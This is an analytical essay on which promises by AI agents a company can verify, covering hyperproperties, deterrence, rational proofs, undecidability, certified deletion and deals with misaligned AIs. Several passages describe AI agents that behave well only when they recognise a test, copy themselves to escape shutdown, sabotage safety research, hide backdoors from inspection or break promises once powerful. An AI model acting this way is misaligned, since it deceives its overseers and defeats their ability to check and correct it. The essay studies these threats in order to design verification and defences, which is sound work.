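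Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such conditions. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set T of runs that a program can produce. For equal treatment it is

$$\forall t,t'\in T:\ \mathrm{bid}(t)\approx\mathrm{bid}(t')\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{decision}(t)=\mathrm{decision}(t')$$

where ≈ means "identical except for nationality". Two finite records are enough to refute it, so it belongs to a class that Clarkson and Schneider call 2-safety. Other conditions need more records. In one of their examples, a system splits a secret into *k* pieces and must never output all of them. If it outputs one piece per run, only somebody who compares *k* runs can show the breach.

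They proved that a condition of this kind on one program is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. The company could therefore give every bid to two copies of the agent, with the nationality changed for one, and have a monitor block the decision if they disagree. Both copies would have to start from the same state and use the same random numbers. Otherwise they might disagree by chance, and the company would need many pairs to tell chance from prejudice. An agent that recognised the altered bid as a test could also behave well for that reason alone. (Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys formal languages for writing such conditions and algorithms for monitoring them.)

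Promises about averages can be impossible to refute. Suppose a supplier promises that its agents, across all their runs, answer complaints in under ten days on average. If the first 100 answers take 40 days each, another 400 that take one day each bring the average down to 8.8 days. No finite set of slow answers refutes the promise, because enough fast ones could always follow. The promise can be made refutable by setting a period for the average or a time limit for each answer.

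An update can also break a hyperproperty just by removing behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always reveals the secret, even though it does nothing that the old version couldn't do. Removing behaviour never breaks an ordinary safety property or equal treatment, but a company can't assume that a more restricted agent keeps all its old commitments.

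### What late detection is worth

If the company can detect a breach only afterwards, the prospect of detection may still deter the agent. Suppose the agent, or the supplier that controls it, cares only about its own expected profit. Cheating brings a gain G, and with probability *p* the company finds out and imposes a penalty L. Keeping the commitment is more profitable if

$$pL>G$$

For a gain of £1 million and a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed £20 million. (If a cheat that is caught also has to return the gain, £19 million is enough.)

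If one supplier among 5,000 is bad, checking 459 at random has only about a 9% chance of finding it, but those checks could still deter a £1 million fraud if the penalty were above about £11 million.

Audits sometimes accuse honest agents too. If the company wrongly penalises an honest agent with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)L > G. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 1%, the penalty must exceed £25 million, and an honest supplier would lose at least £250,000 on average to mistaken penalties. It will presumably charge more to cover this, or refuse the contract.

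The supplier must also be able to pay. A supplier with £5 million in assets can't lose £20 million, so the company would need a detection rate above 20% to deter the same fraud. The company could ask for a deposit instead, but few suppliers would put down £20 million to run one company's payments.

When both sides expect to keep dealing with each other, the loss of future business can serve as the penalty. That stops working in the last round, when there is no future business to lose. Leskelä adds that if the stakes rise over time, an agent has reason to be honest while they are low, whatever it plans to do later. A clean record on £10,000 payments is therefore weak evidence that the agent will be honest about a £10 million one.

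### Paying for the truth

Payment can also give a prover a reason to report a computation correctly. In *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012), the verifier sets the payment using scoring rules, which are formulas for rewarding accurate forecasts, so that the prover earns the most on average only if its answer is right.

Take the faulty payment controller that breaks (a) on one of its eight possible inputs. The prover states the fraction *q* of inputs that cause a violation. The verifier picks one input at random, tests it and pays, in pounds,

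$$64\,\bigl(1-(b-q)^2\bigr)$$

where *b* is 1 if that input causes a violation and 0 if it doesn't. If the true fraction is *p*, the average payment is

$$64\,\bigl(1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2\bigr)$$

which is highest when *q* = *p*. A prover that truthfully says 1/8 earns £57 on average, and one that says 0 earns £56.

The prover sends one number and the verifier runs one test, whereas sum-check needs a round for every variable. Azar and Micali proved that one message is enough for any counting problem of this type. With many rounds, rational proofs cover the same claims as ordinary interactive proofs.

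But the reward for honesty can be tiny. If only one of the 2^300 possible 300-bit invoices causes a violation, a prover that says 0 loses just 2^−600 of the maximum payment. To make that lie cost £1, the verifier would have to offer a maximum payment of about £4 × 10^180. An honest answer still requires counting the violations, so a self-interested prover would skip the count and say 0. A simple scoring rule like this is better for estimating how often something happens than for learning whether it ever does.

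That could make it useful for commitment (c), to choose suppliers that a fair auditor would approve. The company could ask the agent how likely the auditor is to approve each supplier, send the auditor a few suppliers chosen at random, and pay the agent according to its score. An agent that believes the chance is 60% but reports 95% gives up about 12% of the maximum payment on average.

The agent would still lie if a supplier offered it more than that. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, by Chen, McCauley and Singh, assumes that the prover will lie only to increase its payment, an assumption sum-check does not need.

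### When penalties don't deter

All these calculations assume that the penalty reaches whoever decides to cheat. An AI agent usually owns nothing, so a fine falls on its supplier. That gives the supplier a reason to build the agent carefully, but it may not influence an agent with goals of its own. The company could threaten to shut the agent down instead, but that would do little to deter an agent that had already copied itself to another server.

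If the harm can't be reversed, as when an agent publishes customers' medical records, deterrence has to work the first time. It fails if the agent misjudges its chances of being caught or decides to take the risk.

Detection also tends to become less likely as the agent becomes more capable. If the chance of detection falls from 5% to 0.1%, the penalty needed to deter a £1 million fraud rises from £20 million to £1 billion. Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of that chance, and the company may not know that the estimate has changed.

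It is also unclear how much payment affects current models' behaviour. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objection on to Fish. So the company can't assume that a bigger payment or fine would make a model more honest.

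### Would an AI keep its side of a deal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a sufficiently powerful AI to break its promises. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a deal in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence. In return, the AI agrees to spend part of the universe's resources on a good future for them. Once it is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it for keeping all the resources. They don't expect honour to restrain it either, because they see human honour as a shortcut that evolution happened to find and doubt that training would produce the same one.

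Even if an AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell it from one that was lying or mistaken about its future self. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one nothing. The purchase makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. A salesman who can see that you know nothing about cars will bring out a broken one. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people might be unable to tell whether the tools worked.

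A proof checker would help only if somebody had the right theorem to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows of a theorem that could be proved for an AI in an unknown environment and would also imply that the AI would be good for everyone.

In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) are more hopeful, but about a different kind of deal. They consider AIs that secretly work against their developers ("schemers") but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developers to replace it with a stronger model, which may not share its goals. It might therefore accept payment for revealing its own misalignment, pointing out security holes or no longer sabotaging safety research.

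The payment would go to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of it in escrow until investigators with better tools could examine old records and decide whether the AI had kept its word. This improves both parts of the left-hand term in the penalty inequality, because the AI can't keep money it hasn't received, and it has to consider what future investigators might find as well as what today's can. The threat of losing the money works only if people are still in control by then, so it wouldn't deter a breach that would let the AI take over.

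These two deals put different parties at risk. In the one that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, people give up control first and the AI does its part later. Stastny and colleagues want the AI to help first and people to compensate it later, so they regard people's credibility as the main obstacle. Researchers often deceive models in tests, so an AI may reasonably suspect that an offer is another test.

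Both sides accept that weak AIs may keep deals and that very powerful ones probably wouldn't feel bound by them. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a weak AI can't bind its stronger successor, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Stastny and colleagues can agree, because the deals they want are for the weak AI's own help and aren't meant to secure its successor's loyalty.

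They disagree more about whether people can buy enough help from the AI, and check it, while the AI is still weak. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) separates what people could verify at once, such as evidence of misalignment, from what they could verify only later, such as difficult research or a promise not to take over. An AI has to know a lot about AI research to be sure that an offer is genuine, and with that knowledge it can also tell which of its work people can't check. The post suggests buying a month of good work and using it to train a replacement, so that people don't have to trust the original AI for long.

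Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to expose. Transformer points out that an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming might lead an AI to scheme and save the evidence so that it can claim the money.

Leskelä's survey for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is mostly about commitments between AI systems, but its mechanisms raise the same problem of checking. A much more capable arbitrator could examine an agent's intentions, though it might need an enormous advantage, since people still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. If some agents understand others well, they could vouch for them. Simple automatic devices are easier to inspect, but they can't represent most complicated contracts. Leskelä finds serious drawbacks in every mechanism and leaves open how hard it is to hide one's intentions compared with detecting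 that another agent is hiding its own. The other two camps also disagree about this.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose that contest against a superintelligence. Stastny and colleagues want to make their deals before the contest becomes so unequal, and to leave the hardest judgements to investigators with better tools. Their plan needs a long enough period when AIs are capable enough to be worth paying but too weak to take over. The *Taxonomy* post warns that if capabilities jump quickly, deals may stop working almost as soon as they become necessary.

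## Which commitments can no verifier check?

A company that can't check a promise has to fall back on penalties, deals or trust, so it helps to know which promises are really beyond checking. There are three ways a promise can be uncheckable:

- It is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.
- It is infeasible if a method exists but nobody could finish the work.
- It is invisible if the fact in question leaves no trace in anything the verifier can examine.

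### An agent that behaves until another program stops

A payments agent could handle invoices properly while running any computer program, M, one step at a time in the background. If M ever stops, the agent pays out £50,000 without a signature. This agent keeps commitment (a), never to pay out over £10,000 without a human signature, if and only if M runs forever. An algorithm that could determine for every agent whether it keeps (a) could therefore determine for every program whether it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

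A more direct argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a checker always gave a verdict on whether an agent was safe. Somebody could then write an agent that runs the checker on its own code and makes an unsigned payment if the verdict is "safe", but does nothing if it is "unsafe". Either way, the checker would be wrong about this agent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this argument to agents that combine a language model with a computer that runs the programs the model requests.

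Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to nearly every promise about what a program does. Write φ_P for the function that program P computes, meaning the output it gives for each input, if any. Let C be a set of such functions that includes at least one but not all of them. Then

$$\{P:\varphi_P\in C\}\ \text{is undecidable}$$

The proof again uses M. Suppose C contains the function computed by a program that runs forever without any output. (If it doesn't, the same argument works for the functions outside C.) Let Q be a program whose function is not in C. We can then build a program that runs M silently and, if M stops, behaves like Q. If M never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so its function is in C. If M stops, the new program computes the same function as Q, which is not in C. An algorithm that could decide whether a program's function is in C could therefore decide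 whether M stops.

Undecidability is a fact about a whole class of programs. For any single program the answer is yes or no, and somebody may find a proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and misbehaves if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open in November 2026. There is no exception below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test of ordinary length. But if a strong prover settled the conjecture, it could send the company the proof.

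Some programs can be proved safe only with stronger axioms than the company's checker uses. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the checker's axioms and misbehaves if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if those axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, their consistency can't be proved from the axioms themselves.

### Proving "some day" and proving "never"

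If an agent will eventually break (a), the number of steps it takes to do so is finite evidence of this. Anyone with enough time can run the agent for that many steps and see it break (a). No similar kind of evidence covers every agent that will keep (a). Pérez-Acle asks which promises have such evidence when the checker may read the program's code and take as long as it likes.

| Promise, with no time limit | Can one method confirm every breach? | Can one method confirm every case of compliance? |
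|---|---|---|
| Never make a large unsigned payment | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Answer every complaint eventually | No | No |

The last row applies to commitment (b). Suppose a program answers complaints only after M has stopped. It breaks the promise if and only if M never stops, so no method can confirm every breach. Another program could run M for *n* steps when it receives complaint number *n*, and answer only if M hasn't stopped by then. It answers every complaint if and only if M never stops, so no method can confirm every case of compliance either. Reading the code therefore doesn't always settle whether a program keeps (b), a liveness property that no log could refute.

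A program may breach a commitment only after far more steps than a weak verifier can run. Two provers that share quantum entanglement can still convince her that the breach will happen. In *MIP\*=RE*, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check the claim that a program will stop, however long it takes. She sends one question to each prover and gets one answer from each. The provers have a strategy that always convinces her if the program stops, but they succeed with probability at most 1/2 if it never does.

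The protocol starts from a simple one for checking the claim "M stops within *n* steps". Ji and colleagues showed how to compress such protocols, so that the verifier can check a claim about 2^*n* steps with roughly the effort previously needed for *n* steps. They then built a protocol that refers to its own compressed version, which removes the limit on the number of steps. But the provers need more entanglement the longer M runs, so no real provers could do their part for a very long run.

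MIP\* is the class of claims that entangled provers can establish, and RE is the class of claims where a search will eventually confirm every yes. MIP\* can't extend beyond RE, because a computer can search through the provers' possible strategies, using more and more entanglement and precision. Suppose there were also a protocol for every true claim that a program M never stops. A computer could then run M while searching for a winning strategy. Exactly one of the two would finish, which would settle whether M stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program. Entangled provers can therefore establish every true claim that a program will eventually do something, but not every true claim that it never will.

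This boundary depends on the mathematical description of entanglement. Ji and colleagues use the standard description, in which each prover measures its own separate system. In a more general description, both provers measure one shared system, and the order of their measurements must not affect the results. Lin (2025), in *MIPco=coRE*, proved that provers of this more general type can establish every true "never stops" claim, but not every true "stops" claim. The company can't use this result because nobody knows how to build provers that go beyond the standard description. Lin notes that a known game could in theory test whether such provers are physically possible, but its sets of questions and answers have about 10^20 elements, too many for an experiment.

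### Accepting only what comes with a proof

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021) use the halting problem to argue that strict containment is impossible, because it would require predicting whether a program will harm people. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary program and then harms people, so it does harm if and only if the arbitrary program halts. They dismiss formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

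Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and that developers can instead build AI systems from parts with proven properties and ensure that they always stop. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a filter that passes each output to a judge program and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the model inside it does. An agent that works in a loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds, because otherwise it might never produce anything to judge. Somebody still has to write the judge, which the paper acknowledges is the main difficulty in practice.

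The payment gate is a filter of this kind, and its judge is one line long. So Melo and colleagues have the stronger argument for commitments like (a). Alfonseca and colleagues have a stronger case about "never harm anyone", because nobody can write a judge for it. But the difficulty there is specifying the commitment, which would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

A company that accepts only programs with proofs of safety will reject some harmless ones. Franco and Gershenson show how to construct such a harmless program for any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent. In each round, their agent runs the method on its own code for a little longer than before. If the method certifies the agent within that time, the agent does something dangerous. Otherwise, it does something harmless. Certifying the agent would make it dangerous, so a method that never approves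 an unsafe agent can't certify it, and the agent stays harmless. Pérez-Acle proves that a harmless program like this needs to be only slightly longer than the checker that can't certify it.

But an honest supplier has no reason to write such a program, and hard cases were rare among the 2.2 million random programs in Pérez-Acle's simulations. A dishonest supplier can write one, but the company will refuse it. Undecidability therefore makes the company's check less complete but no less sound. A gatekeeper, as Pérez-Acle puts it, needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program.

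Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one finite system doesn't carry over to whatever that system turns itself into. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether its safety will survive the next change, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. For the payment gate, the company can avoid this problem with a loader that demands a proof with every new version, and the agent behind the gate can change freely. (The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the company judges each version from outside.)

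The guarantee covers only what the gate controls. Franco and Gershenson point out that restricting an agent to a list of approved tools achieves little if one of the tools is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass the interpreter a forbidden program as data. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the company needs a proof that covers the agents together.

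When nobody has proved that an agent will never do something, the nearest weaker commitment is that it won't do it before a set date. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction and shutdown), but that a verifier can efficiently check for violations within a fixed number of steps. The payments agent works for one year on machines with limited memory, so every question about its program is, strictly speaking, decidable.

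### Checks that nobody could finish

Even a question about what a program does within a time limit can take too long to answer. A checker can find out whether a program misbehaves within T steps on a given input by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't do much better than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before step T, the program still has time to make the answer wrong. Even a program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 2^100 steps, which is too many for a checker to run. Franco and Gershenson prove that for agents with limited context, stored values and running time, the question is as hard as any in PSPACE.

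These limits apply to a verifier that works alone. An interactive proof can reduce the verifier's work, but in the hardest cases the honest prover must then do an infeasible amount of work.

The company might prefer a short written proof that anyone can check later. Such proofs can't exist for every true claim that "no input does X" unless NP = coNP, for the following reason:

1. Take any logical formula with *n* yes-or-no variables, and write a program that reads *n* bits and makes an unsigned payment if they make the formula true.
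2. The claim "no input triggers an unsigned payment" is then true exactly if nothing makes the formula true.
3. Every claim in coNP translates into a claim of this kind. If all the true ones had short proofs that a computer could check quickly, every claim in coNP would also be in NP.
4. Each class contains the other's questions with yes and no exchanged, so the two classes would be the same.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, then whatever proof language the company chooses, some safe programs have no short proof in it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't change this, because the new algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial. (For computations that consult an oracle, Barbara and colleagues proved their limit on short checks without relying on an open conjecture.)

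Testing can't fill the gap. Suppose exactly one of 2^100 possible invoices triggers an unsigned payment. A trillion random tests are about 2^40 tests, so they find the bad invoice with probability

$$\frac{2^{40}}{2^{100}}=2^{-60}$$

or about one in 10^18. At a billion tests a second, the company would need about 20 trillion years for an even chance of finding it.

A trillion clean tests support a claim about how often breaches occur. If three or more invoices in every trillion caused a breach, the chance of seeing none in a trillion tests would be at most 5%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below three in a trillion for invoices drawn in the same way as the tests. This low rate doesn't protect the company from a supplier that knows which invoice causes a breach, because the supplier can send that invoice deliberately and only needs to do so once.

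Reading the model's weights may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors, proves that no efficient examiner can tell some models with hidden faults from sound ones, even with the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. The version with full access covers only particular learning methods, so it doesn't show that every model could hide such a fault. Still, a company that receives a finished model from a supplier it distrusts can't rely on inspection to rule one out.

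The closest weaker commitment is that each action will pass a check before it takes effect, as with the Airlock or the payment gate. If no such check can recognise a harm in time, the company has only the claim about rates.

### A copy in a drawer

Commitment (d), to keep no copy of customer data, is uncheckable for a different reason. Suppose the company could exchange messages with the supplier, under some protocol, to check that the supplier had deleted every copy. An honest supplier deletes the data, follows the protocol and passes. A dishonest one first copies the data to a disk, puts the disk in a drawer, and then does exactly what the honest supplier would do. The company receives the same messages in both cases, so it is just as likely to accept the dishonest supplier as the honest one.

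This argument holds for any number of rounds, any amount of computing power and any cryptographic assumption. Even a company that could answer every question about every program wouldn't know about the drawer. The argument doesn't apply to the test that fills a device's memory with random data, but only because that test concerns one device with a known amount of memory and no outside help.

Copying ordinary bits leaves the original unchanged. Quantum states are different, because no physical process can make a perfect copy of an unknown one. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this fact to design an encryption scheme with certified deletion. In simplified form, it works like this:

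1. The company prepares a row of qubits and stores a random bit in each. It uses one of two incompatible measurement settings, chosen at random for each qubit. Measuring a qubit in its own setting reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit.
2. It encrypts a customer record with the bits stored in setting A, and keeps the bits stored in setting B as a check. It gives the supplier the qubits and the encrypted record, but doesn't reveal which qubits are which.
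3. To delete the record, the supplier measures every qubit in setting B and sends back the results.
4. The company compares them with its check bits.

An honest deletion reproduces all the check bits and destroys the bits needed to read the record. If the supplier secretly measures a qubit in setting A, half the time it has picked a check qubit, and then its answer is wrong half the time. It gets away with this on 100 qubits with probability (3/4)^100, or about one in three trillion. Broadbent and Islam proved that more elaborate strategies fail too. Once the supplier has passed the check, it can't recover the record even if it later learns the key and has unlimited computing power. (Real equipment makes errors, so the company has to tolerate a few mismatches.)

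However, the supplier must not have read the record before deleting it, because anyone with the key can decrypt the record into ordinary bits and keep a copy. The payments agent has to read account numbers to do its job, so the scheme could protect only records that it stored and never opened. In 2022, James Bartusek and Dakshita Khurana showed how to add certified deletion to encryption that lets a server compute on data without reading it. An agent could in principle work that way, but both sides would need quantum equipment, and the supplier's would have to preserve the qubits until deletion.

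With ordinary data, the company can ask for weaker commitments that cover only particular places. The supplier can prove that a certain server has erased its memory, or use remote attestation to show that only a known program could decrypt the data. The company can also keep the database itself and release one record at a time, which limits how much anyone could have copied. It can also add fake customers with their own email addresses to the database. If one of these addresses receives an advertisement, somebody has used a copy, although receiving none doesn't show that no copy exists.

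### Promises about motives

Suppose the agent promises to choose suppliers for the company's benefit and not for its own. If that means only that it would choose well in every possible situation, the promise is about conduct, and the limits on undecidable and infeasible claims apply. But people usually also mean that the agent's motive is to benefit the company. An agent that cares about the company and one that wants to avoid being replaced might make all the same choices. A protocol that checks only what they do can't tell them apart, for the same reason that it can't reveal the disk in the drawer.

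A company that has the agent's code can look at more than its choices. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem covers only traits that depend on a program's inputs and outputs. Two programs can compute the same function while one of them writes a secret into its memory along the way and then erases it, where somebody watching the memory could read it. Whether a program does this is a question about how it computes, so Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable. Fox argues on these grounds that Alfonseca and colleagues reached some of their conclusions too quickly. (Their halting construction doesn't use Rice's theorem, so it still shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do a given harmful thing.)

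Motives may be traits of this kind too. If so, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out reading them from the weights, but that doesn't make it easy. Nobody has a formal definition of a motive that a proof checker could use. And if an efficient examiner with full access can miss a fault that changes a model's behavior, it could presumably also miss a motive that hasn't yet affected that behavior.

Instead of a promise not to be swayed by bribes, the company can ask for the nearest commitment it can check, which is again about conduct. The agent would promise that its choice won't change when a bidder offers a commission, and the company can test this with paired runs, as it would for a bidder's nationality. Because the agent might recognise such tests, the company can also have a separate program remove all mention of commissions before the bids reach the agent. If the agent has no other way to learn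 of an offer, it can't act on one, whatever its motives.
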